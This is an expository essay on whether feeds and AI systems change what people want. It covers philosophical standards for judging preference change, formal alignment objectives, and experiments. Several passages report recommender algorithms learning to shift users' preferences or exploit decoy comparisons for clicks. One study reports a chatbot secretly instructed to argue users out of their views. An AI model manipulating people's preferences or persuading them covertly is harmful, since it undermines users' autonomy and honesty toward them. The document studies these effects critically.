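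People can even be glad of a choice that was plainly a bad one. Pettigrew adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Should she not wait, she will love the child she has and prefer that child to any other she might have had. She will be glad she didn't wait, but that is a poor reason not to. (Much of what seems wrong with her choice is the child's illness, so the case does less to show that later preferences are a bad measure of her own welfare.)

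In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described a problem closer to the one feeds raise. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He is no longer frustrated, but that hardly shows he loses nothing by going without them. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, using the term more narrowly than von Weizsäcker did, for wants that people unknowingly adjust to what they can get. If Nadia's feed stopped offering documentaries and she then decided they were dull, her contentment would be weak evidence that she had lost nothing.

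Elster thought one could distinguish such cases from learning by checking whether the change reverses. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if the branch hung lower, whereas someone who has tried both options and learned which she likes will keep her preference when both are available. So one could test Nadia's preference by putting the documentaries back in her feed. If she still chose chess after watching a few, sour grapes would not explain her taste.

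### Asking both selves

One could accept a nudge only if the person favoured it beforehand and was glad of it afterwards. This rule protects the man who wanted to remain child-free, but Pettigrew shows that it can fail too, using a second man he calls Unhappy Parent. The table gives Pettigrew's numbers for how much each man values the two lives.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
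| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either man stays child-free, he keeps the values he had before. Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. Pettigrew thinks Unhappy Parent would do better to remain child-free and live with a slight regret.

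The reverse case is a problem for the test of a sub-optimal equilibrium. Suppose in the spring Nadia values an evening of documentaries at 12 and an evening of chess at 8. A summer of chess makes her keener on everything she watches, so she now values chess at 60 and documentaries at 64. She ranks documentaries first both before and after the summer, so the change is a harm by this test. Yet she now spends her evenings on chess, which she values at 60, instead of on documentaries, which she valued at 12.

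Dixit and Norman would reply that values from different tastes are not amounts of the same thing. If so, neither example works, and agreement between the selves may be the most anyone can ask for. But people seem to make such comparisons. Someone who recovers from depression may say that everything is worth more to her than before, including the things she likes least, and it is hard to believe that her claim is meaningless.

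### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Whoever chooses now is choosing for the whole group, much as the head of an activist collective chooses for members with different aims. The value of an outcome *o* is then a weighted sum:

$$V(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)$$

Here *u* is how much self *i* values that outcome, and *w* is the weight given to that self. Suppose the present self gets three times the weight of the future self. For Happy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and staying child-free is worth 12. For Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth 99, and staying child-free is worth 120. Pettigrew would therefore allow a nudge towards adoption for Happy Parent and forbid it for Unhappy Parent.

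He sets some limits on the weights. Every self gets at least a little weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self whose sacrifices now benefit the person may be entitled to more, and so may a future self whom the decision will especially affect. Within these limits, people may favour the selves they identify with most. Since a person's weights will probably change too, a nudge must be acceptable under both the weights they use before it and those they use after it.

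This handles Unhappy Parent well, but it also supports the nudge that made trouble for Thaler and Sunstein's test. With Pettigrew's numbers, adopting scores higher as soon as Happy Parent's future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight, because that self is so enthusiastic. A feed that turned mild tastes into obsessions, and then satisfied them, could score very well by this standard. Rescaling the values so that every self's favourite option counts as 1 and its least favourite as 0 might prevent that, but it would also remove the fall from 120 to 12, and Unhappy Parent's sum would then favour adopting.

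Pettigrew also recognises that many people have never decided how much weight to give their other selves. He thinks a government should not nudge such people towards ends they would not have chosen if asked, because that would abuse its power to shape what its citizens want. He suggests the same may apply to anyone else with very significant power over a person's life, which could include a large platform.

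### Information, reflection and wants about wants

Another approach, correcting people's mistakes and then seeing what they want, deals with false beliefs about the tonic, but two selves can both be fully informed and still value different things. Thaler and Sunstein's test already gives people all the evidence and unlimited time to think, and Happy Parent is still glad of the nudge.

Theorists also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Pettigrew considers a man who pays £140 a month into his pension and could pay £200, but doesn't want to because he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. Some call this irrational and others don't, so they would reach different conclusions about what he "really" wants. Pettigrew would nearly always use the person's own idea of rationality. A platform that claimed to serve its users' informed preferences would have to settle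 the same question whenever a user wanted another clip now more than sleep later.

Meta-preferences, or second-order desires in Frankfurt's terms, can give an answer that ordinary preferences can't. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all, but would like to value it a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he admires, and he is sure that spending time with her would change him. An evening of joking with Gail is a waste of time by his ordinary preferences but just what he needs by his meta-preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists should use data on meta-preferences to refine their welfare rankings, since these data show what people identify with and who they wish to become.

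This seems the right standard for Giang, but other people's ideals may serve them badly. Suppose a woman believes comedy is vulgar and wants to stop enjoying it. A feed slowly weakens her taste for it until it is gone, nothing replaces it, and her evenings are duller. Her tastes now match her ideal, but it is hard to call this a benefit. A feed may also have produced both the ideal and the desire, as Lippke feared of advertising. And many people have no meta-preference that would help. Nadia, for example, may never have wondered whether she ought to prefer chess to documentaries.

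### Measures that don't depend on wants

One can avoid choosing among preferences by asking whether Nadia is happier, healthier or more accomplished. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) set a similar ultimate goal for AI systems, which is a person's true well-being over time. They include objective flourishing in this as well as satisfied preferences, and accept that nobody can observe it directly.

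Parfit's poet is a difficult case for a standard based on happiness alone. Suppose he wants to write poems more than anything else, even if it won't make him happy. By that standard, a feed that quietly put him off poetry would have done him good, but he could reasonably complain that it had cost him what he cared about most. A list of objective goods might include poetry under achievement and so support his complaint. But it could also justify pressing poetry on him after he had lost interest.

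Someone also has to write the list, and many people would not trust a platform or a government to do it. This matters less when the harm is severe and familiar. For example, a platform doesn't need a complete theory of the good life to recognise that it is making its users lose sleep.

### Wants that people choose

In most of these cases, a change of values simply happens to someone. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, instead model people who adopt a worldview, which then shapes how they judge their experiences. In choosing one, they consider how the future would look from the worldview they have now and from the one they would have then. "Mindset flexibility" is the trait that determines how much each of these counts. If *α* is a person's present outlook and *α′* a possible new one, the new one is worth

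$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha',z(\alpha'))+\lambda\,U(\alpha,z(\alpha'))$$

where *z(α′)* is what she would do with the new outlook and *λ* is the weight on her present one.

Suppose an evening of documentaries is worth 6 to Nadia and an evening of chess 4, but chess would be worth 10 if she came to think of herself as a chess lover. Keeping her present outlook gives her 6. Changing it gives her 10(1 − *λ*) + 4*λ*, which is more than 6 if *λ* is less than two-thirds. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that when there are two possible actions, the best outlook in this one-step problem is always one of the two most extreme.

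The formula resembles Pettigrew's weighted sum, but it is meant to explain how people change, not whether they should. An outlook may still have some authority because the person chose it. Someone who deliberately learned to like chess has less to complain about than someone who gradually came to like it without noticing. But a feed can influence that choice by changing what is available. If Nadia's feed showed her almost nothing except quarrels, she might choose to like them because it would be convenient, much as the fox stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach.

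### Penalising a recommender for changing its users

Engineers face the same choice of standard, because they have to give a recommender system something to maximise. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe how to predict the way a new recommender would change people's preferences before a company deploys it, and how to train the recommender to change them less.

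The researchers first model how preferences change. A neural network takes what a recommender has shown people and what they picked, estimates their preferences at each step, and uses these estimates to predict their next choice. The researchers can then run the network forward to simulate users of a recommender that nobody has used yet.

Next, they need a baseline to compare the result with. One option is the preferences people started with. The other is how those preferences would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would use the preferences people would develop if they could see and consider everything available, but no such data exists. They use a random recommender instead because it at least isn't optimising for anything.

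The distance from a baseline is

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where *x* is the item a user picks at time *t*, *u* represents her preferences at that time and *u*ˢᵃᶠᵉ those she would have had under the baseline. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives how much someone with those preferences would get out of it. The distance is large when Nadia is keen on things that would have left the other Nadia cold. The researchers subtract a penalty for each of the two distances from the engagement that the recommender is trying to maximise.

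They tested this on simulated users whose preferences follow a modified version of Bernheim and colleagues' model. Each user expects the next feed to look like the current one and drifts towards preferences that such a feed would satisfy. Preferences are points on a circle, like compass directions, and most users start near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably around 80 degrees, and even more so around 270, so a recommender that moves them there gets more engagement.

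The table compares results for recommenders that maximise engagement one step at a time and others that plan ahead. Each row uses a different set of preferences to judge the items users picked.

| Preferences used to judge | One step, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | One step, with penalty | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
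| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Sum** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **12.90** | **16.05** |

Without a penalty, a recommender that planned ahead produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things worth nothing to them by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a platform might disagree.

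The penalised recommender's high total is expected, since the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. But they got almost as high a total, 15.52, when they trained the recommender on users simulated by the network, which had learned only from what people saw and picked. So the method did not depend on knowing exactly how preferences change. The method still assumed a known rule for how people choose given their preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some such assumption is unavoidable. The researchers also designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would raise engagement, which leaves open whether it does so on a real platform.

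### Why the baseline should count

Calling the random feed's effects "natural" may make them sound better than they are. A random feed still influences people through whatever the catalogue contains. If half the catalogue is quarrels, Nadia will see many of them. In the simulation, users of the random feed drifted mostly towards 80 degrees, and nothing in the model makes 80 degrees better than 270. A random feed might also never have shown Nadia enough chess to find out she liked it, so the penalty would discourage a discovery she might be grateful for.

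Carroll and colleagues reason that nobody knows which changes are good, but a recommender that stays close to changes we more or less trust is unlikely to do much damage. They don't claim that the baseline is ideal. Their argument from caution has some force when a system is new and its effects on millions of people would be hard to undo, but much less when people would be badly off without the system. Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline of not intervening is unsuitable where people's preferences already involve addiction or discrimination. If Nadia were developing a gambling habit on her own, this baseline would penalise a feed that got her interested in chess instead.

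### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether some better objective would solve the problem. They extend the standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions so that the person's way of judging the results can change:

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

At each of *H* steps, the system takes an action *a* that moves the world from one state *s* to the next. *R* is the score that a person in state of mind *θ* would give that step. Anyone using the formula must first decide whose state of mind *θ* represents.

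In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob currently never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his present judgement, but it makes him a believer, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system scores each exposure by his judgement at the time, converting him is worthwhile from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders that maximise long-run engagement in effect use this objective.

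They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end | It pays even more, because the original Bob has no say |
| Initial | The person's at the start | It can lock people into the views they began with |
| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people develop better views than that |
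| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but their views must develop as they would have anyway | Often, the only option is to do nothing |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can do less |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often, the only option is to do nothing |

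The system can influence which version of a person judges it. If a version of Bob that it can create scores its actions, it has an incentive to create the version that scores them highest. Using a fixed version as the judge removes that incentive, but the system may still change the person in order to satisfy that version's preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his initial wishes, the best assistant makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he becomes. Requiring every version to agree would protect both Bob and Derek, but Bob's two versions disagree about everything that matters, so the system could do nothing for him.

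Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looked only two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob. But one that looked one step ahead would show people clickbait, because it would not account for the trust it was losing. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires that every version of the person be at least as well off, by their own judgement, as they would be if the system did nothing. If any policies meet this condition, it picks one of them that can't be replaced by another to make one version better off without making a different version worse off. Carroll and colleagues think its main fault is that it is too cautious, but Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent example suggests that it can also be too permissive. The man in the example prefers being a parent both before and after he adopts,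 so ParetoUD would require the system to push him into adopting, even though he would have valued the life he gave up ten times as much.

The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable. With novels in place of conspiracy theories, for instance, Bob becomes a boy whose English teacher gave him a taste for fiction. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

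### A limit on how far and how fast

Instead of deciding which changes are good, a designer could limit how much a system changes people at all. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of this kind, which they call bounded influence. Let *π* be the system's way of acting and *π*₀ a baseline for comparison. The gap between a person's expected preferences under the two at time *t* is

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

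where *d* is some measure of distance. The system must then satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for every }t.$$

*B* is meant to limit the total amount of change, and *δ*ₘₐₓ its speed. The baseline can vary with the setting; for an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would have done.

As written, however, the second condition limits how far a person is from the baseline at any time, not how quickly she got there. Suppose that Nadia's liking for chess would stay at 3 out of 10 under the baseline, and that *δ*ₘₐₓ is 3 and *B* is 8. One feed raises her liking by a point a month, to 4, 5, 6 and then 7. Another raises it to 6 in the first month, holds it there for the second, and then lets it fall back to 3. The gradual feed breaks both limits, with a gap of 4 in the last month and a total of 10, while the abrupt one stays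 within both, with a largest gap of 3 and a total of 6. To limit speed, the condition would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one month to the next.

The total also keeps rising after a change has stopped, so a lasting taste for chess uses up more of the budget than a brief obsession. Because the formula compares averages, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. A feed that was equally likely to raise Nadia's liking for chess by 3 points or lower it by 3 would leave the average unchanged and count as having no influence.

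A better formula could fix these faults, but it would still need values for *B* and *δ*ₘₐₓ, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. It would also treat a change for the better the same as an equally large change for the worse. They therefore combine the formula with other constraints, for example that the system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate and that people should endorse the whole course of events when they look back on it. That last constraint uses the preferences people have at the end, so a feed could meet it by making Nadia glad of what the feed had done.

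## Whether feeds do change what people want

Penalties and limits on preference change matter only if feeds change preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that they do. He thought an algorithm designed to maximise the chance that users click on what it shows them would "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm could get more clicks by making users more extreme. He listed a resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

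A platform can get more clicks from users with predictable tastes, even if they are no more interested overall. Suppose Omar clicks on half of the political posts he sees and half of the chess clips, while Nadia clicks on 90 percent of the political posts and 10 percent of the chess clips. Each would click on half the posts in an even mix of the two. But a feed that shows Nadia only politics gets nine clicks per ten posts on average, while any mix gets only five from Omar. If the feed could change Omar's tastes to match Nadia's, it would gain four clicks per ten posts.

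The economist Zach Groff agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost among random variation and the much larger gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. He also distinguished changing what people want from showing them something new. If a feed introduces Omar to a good political channel, he is likely to watch later videos from it, so the introduction increases expected engagement. But Omar may only have learned that the channel exists. Evidence for Russell's claim would have to show that feeds change what people want while what they know stays the same.

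In 2021, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed the most widely read arguments for worrying about recommender systems and found them unconvincing. Many of the problems they described seemed to predate recommender systems. He accepted that the companies' incentive to keep people scrolling was a reason to raise the hypothesis but not to believe it. He considered armchair theories about billions of very different people only slightly better than guesswork, and thought even mediocre data should override them. He was more confident that people could eventually build effective tools for persuasion if they tried.

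### When an algorithm gains by changing people

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how training feeds only on short-run results can fail to stop them from learning to change what users want. Such training seems a simple safeguard because changing Nadia's wants does not increase a reward that counts only tonight's clicks. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve an algorithm's results, and hidden if the algorithm would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. A short horizon hides the incentive to change people without removing it, so another part of the training may reveal it.

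They tested this with a simple game. At each step, an algorithm can invest or not. Investing loses the algorithm half a point now but gains it one point at the next step, so an algorithm that always invests does better in the long run. One that learns only from its immediate reward should never invest, and simple short-horizon algorithms almost never did. For a feed, investing might mean showing Nadia a quarrel that she will probably skip tonight but that will make her fonder of quarrels tomorrow.

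Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies of the algorithm at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but in large groups the copies often ended up investing. Those that happened to have invested earlier were collecting returns when performance was compared, so they did well and were duplicated. Keeping whichever version of a ranking does best over several months carries this danger, as mentioned earlier.

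Even without this selection, a standard learning method called Q-learning sometimes failed the test. In three runs out of five, it invested about 80 to 90 percent of the time, although only immediate rewards were supposed to count. It usually repeated its last action, so most investments came right after another one, and it counted the return on the earlier investment as a reward for the later one.

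One remedy is to keep moving algorithms between groups of users, so that if one algorithm acts to gain a later benefit, another receives it. This worked well in the game but failed in a simulated news feed. In that simulation, showing people a topic always increased their interest in it, and people came back more often if the top article suited them. Selecting among twenty recommenders made their predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

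The simulated recommenders improved their results both by changing users and by losing the ones they couldn't predict. The two effects are easy to confuse on a real platform. If its users become more political on average, the recommender may have interested chess fans in politics, or the chess fans may have left.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied algorithms that plan ahead. These use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that platforms such as Facebook have begun to use this method, and they propose a test for tampering. The test compares the algorithm with the same one trained in a world where recommendations could not affect what people want later. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the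 real algorithm is exploiting its influence on users.

In one simulation, a recommender chooses thirty articles in a row from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes simulated users like articles from their own side more. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles the user now liked more. It did not do this to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not change.

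A rough calculation shows how this could get the recommender more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the left-wing user if his tastes stayed the same. Suppose instead that the recommender shows him eight left-wing articles and then seven right-wing ones, and that this raises his chance of clicking on left-wing articles to 75 percent, the highest the simulation allows. The first fifteen articles would get about 4 clicks and the next fifteen, all left-wing, about 11, for a total of 15.

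A cruder recommender, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept using the most successful one, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training kept producing the tampering strategy when a safer one did nearly as well. But the crude recommender also made people more partisan, by accident, because its random phase showed them some articles from the other side. Its success therefore doesn't show that a recommender could avoid changing users' views without losing clicks.

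### What the simulations build in

The simulated users become more partisan because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule that makes them do so. They based the rule loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and they say it greatly simplifies what happens to real people. Krueger and colleagues likewise state that their users' interests change "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender. These simulations can show that an algorithm will exploit a human weakness if the weakness exists, but not that it exists. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulates recommenders deliberately designed to manipulate users, and states that the work is not meant to prove that this is happening or is even possible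 with current methods.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in a simulation where only the chance of a click matters. But Groff asked which of these a feed changes, and that can't be determined from clicks.

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, separate wants from clicks more carefully. Before seeing any recommendations, each simulated user scores every item individually, which gives a record of what that user likes. The researchers then test various recommenders on the users and measure what share of the clicks goes to items the users had scored highly. Recommenders that got more clicks tended to get a smaller share of them from those items.

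Some did this by exploiting comparisons. People are more likely to choose an item if they have just seen a similar but worse one in the same list, so a recommender can sell Nadia a mediocre chess course by putting a terrible one above it, even if she wants chess no more than before. When Zhu and colleagues simulated a series of recommendations instead of a single list, the recommenders that used people's recent history also caused larger changes in what users liked. In both settings, recommenders became more manipulative when their training data came from manipulative recommenders.

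A feed could also change what people want without any incentive to do so. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse an algorithm that treats users' tastes as fixed, although their tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. If the algorithm mostly recommends what has worked so far and explores little, its users' tastes can grow further apart. The drift is again an assumption of the model, but if it is realistic, proving that a feed has no incentive to change people would not prove that it leaves them unchanged.

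### Songs, books and a bedtime reminder

Laboratory experiments show that a recommendation can affect how much people say they like something. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), Cheung, Shih and colleagues played ten-second excerpts to thirty people who had already said which songs they liked. Before each excerpt, a recommendation system predicted that the listener would like or dislike it. A prediction of "dislike" lowered ratings of songs the listeners liked by 0.78 on a scale from 1 to 9, while a prediction of "like" raised ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55.

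Each listener used three systems, which were right 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Listeners soon trusted the most accurate one most. For the same songs, a "dislike" from the most accurate system lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more than a "dislike" from the least accurate one.

The listeners gave their ratings immediately after the music. They may have enjoyed the song less, or they may have enjoyed it as usual but doubted their own reaction because a reliable system had contradicted it. Neither would necessarily change what they wanted to hear the following week. The researchers could have tested for such a change by inviting them back to choose songs with no predictions on the screen.

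Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for a much slower effect in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The hypothesis was that Amazon had made its customers more predictable by making it harder for them to change their tastes. The paper's measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up the signals of interest a person gives between a peak and a trough in their interest in one category of books. Suppose Nadia's interest in thrillers, measured by how many she rates and how highly, falls from an unusual high to an unusual low, with readings of 8, 6 and 5 in between. Her barrier is 8 + 6 + 5 = 19. If there were only a single reading of 6 in between, it would be 6.

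The barrier rose over the twenty years, and the rise was highly statistically significant. But Rystrøm warns of several weaknesses, and the finding is poor evidence that recommendations caused the change. The data cover what people rated, not what Amazon recommended to them. Amazon's catalogue also grew enormously over the same period and its customers changed, and the study has no comparison group that bought books without recommendations. Even a very small trend can be statistically significant in a sample this large.

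The measure is also defined only for people whose tastes changed, and the final analysis covers about 50,000 of some 15 million customers. If recommendations had kept someone reading only thrillers for twenty years, the analysis would leave that person out. It would also leave out anyone whose interest fell abruptly, with no measurements in between.

Randomised experiments provide a comparison group, and one of them shows how easily an observer could mistake a change in the feed for a change in its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a large short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. For a week, between one and five in the morning, the platform gave a higher ranking to videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for randomly chosen users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent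 and their total use by 2.18 percent, and they were still using the app more than other users weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the algorithm learned. It had been showing some people few celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that they liked them. The campaign gave it that information, and it went on recommending more videos of the same kind. If this is right, people's wants may have stayed the same while the feed got better at matching them. Someone who saw only the rise in screen time might have concluded that the campaign had given people a new taste.

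The week of celebrity videos may also have made some viewers fonder of celebrities, and a better-informed algorithm would then build on the new liking. To separate this change in taste from the effect of the algorithm's learning, researchers could stop the algorithm from learning anything from the campaign week for half of the users who saw the videos. If those users also watched more celebrities afterwards, the algorithm's learning could not explain it. Luo and colleagues also describe the algorithm as getting closer to users' true preferences, but it was learning from what people watched at three in the morning, when their viewing is least likely to show what they want on reflection.

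### Political feeds

Most of the large experiments on real feeds have measured political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. They reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but that their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly. In a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

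An experiment with a YouTube-like site had a similar result. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported giving nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted video recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views, although the exposure was short.

Experiments on X have found more. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported on 1,256 users whose feeds they had re-ranked for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

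In a longer experiment, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched in the other direction did not move back. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was gone.

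This experiment comes closer than the others to showing a lasting change in what people want to read. But X users keep following an account unless they remove it, and some may not have bothered to do so. One could test this by removing the accounts from users' lists and seeing who follows them again.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A feed might change people too slowly and subtly for a ten-day experiment to detect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slow, hidden influence using a chatbot instead of a feed. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to an ordinary version or to one with a secret instruction. For eight weeks,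 the version with the secret instruction argued against each person's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

The hidden arguments moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some of the group with the ordinary assistant had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, and this moved their opinions by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have changed the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden arguments was building up.

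One reason for the difference is that the assistant rarely had a chance to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret version had seen it mentioned, so the researchers gave everyone an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss. By the end, 40 percent had still never seen the subject mentioned. But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Among people who received a hidden argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered the most chances to raise the subject received over twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short. Hidden conversations contained a median of 54 words about a basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

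The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers asked people for their opinion straight after it, whereas days or weeks could have passed since the last hidden argument. Another test gives some idea of how much such effects fade. In the third week, the researchers had paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which took either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version made people's attitudes 0.168 standard deviations more favourable at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60 percent of the effect remained.

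People with the secret version were also slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues think these reactions would discourage a company from trying the same thing, since arguing more often or more forcefully would be easier to detect.

A feed faces fewer of these obstacles. The assistant had to wait for Nadia to mention money or work, but a feed chooses every item she sees and can show her politics at any time. It can also learn from her reactions, whereas the assistant's instruction stayed the same for eight weeks. However, the assistant was instructed to change people's minds, and nothing in an ordinary feed has that aim. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that hidden influence must become large if it continues long enough, but weaker evidence about how strong a feed's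 influence is. It also measured opinions about one policy, and people can change their minds about a policy because they learn something about it.

Large changes in a few people could also produce this average. If 34 people in every thousand had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average would still be 0.034. Only the total might matter to a political campaign, but judging whether a feed has harmed someone requires knowing whether it changed many people slightly or a few people a lot.

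Open persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that an AI system was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The donors may have come to care more about children abroad, but they may equally have learned what the charity does, or given because the request was hard to refuse.

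### What has changed, and for how long

The table grades these results by the kind of change the researchers measured. A change in behaviour or attitude may reflect a change in what people want, but it can also come from new information, a habit or a different set of options.

| Experiment or data | What changed | How long it lasted | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, songs | Reported liking | Measured within moments | Doubt about one's own reaction |
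| Rystrøm, books | Pattern of ratings | A trend over twenty years | A changing catalogue and changing customers |
| Luo and colleagues, bedtime videos | Behaviour | Weeks after the campaign | The algorithm learned existing tastes |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Behaviour, but not attitudes | Measured over three months | People had a less engaging feed |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Attitude to the other party | Measured over ten days | New beliefs about how its supporters behave |
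| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Attitudes and accounts followed | Follows continued without the ranking | New information, or not bothering to unfollow |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments | Opinion on one policy, slightly | No sign of building up | New information about the policy |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Behaviour | A donation during the experiment | New information, or social pressure |

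The usual rival explanation is that feeds change people's beliefs rather than their wants, but few of these experiments measured the two separately. The MovieLens researchers measured beliefs about films, and concluded that recommendations influenced those beliefs and that the beliefs helped to explain what people watched. That would fit Groff's account better than Russell's.

None of the results meets Groff's condition that wants change while information stays the same. This doesn't show that feeds leave wants alone, because hardly anyone has tested that. Years of music lessons can change what a person wants to hear, and it would be surprising if years of videos chosen by a feed never did anything similar. But the experiments don't estimate how often this happens or how large the change is, so Russell's claim about the fate of NATO goes far beyond what they show.

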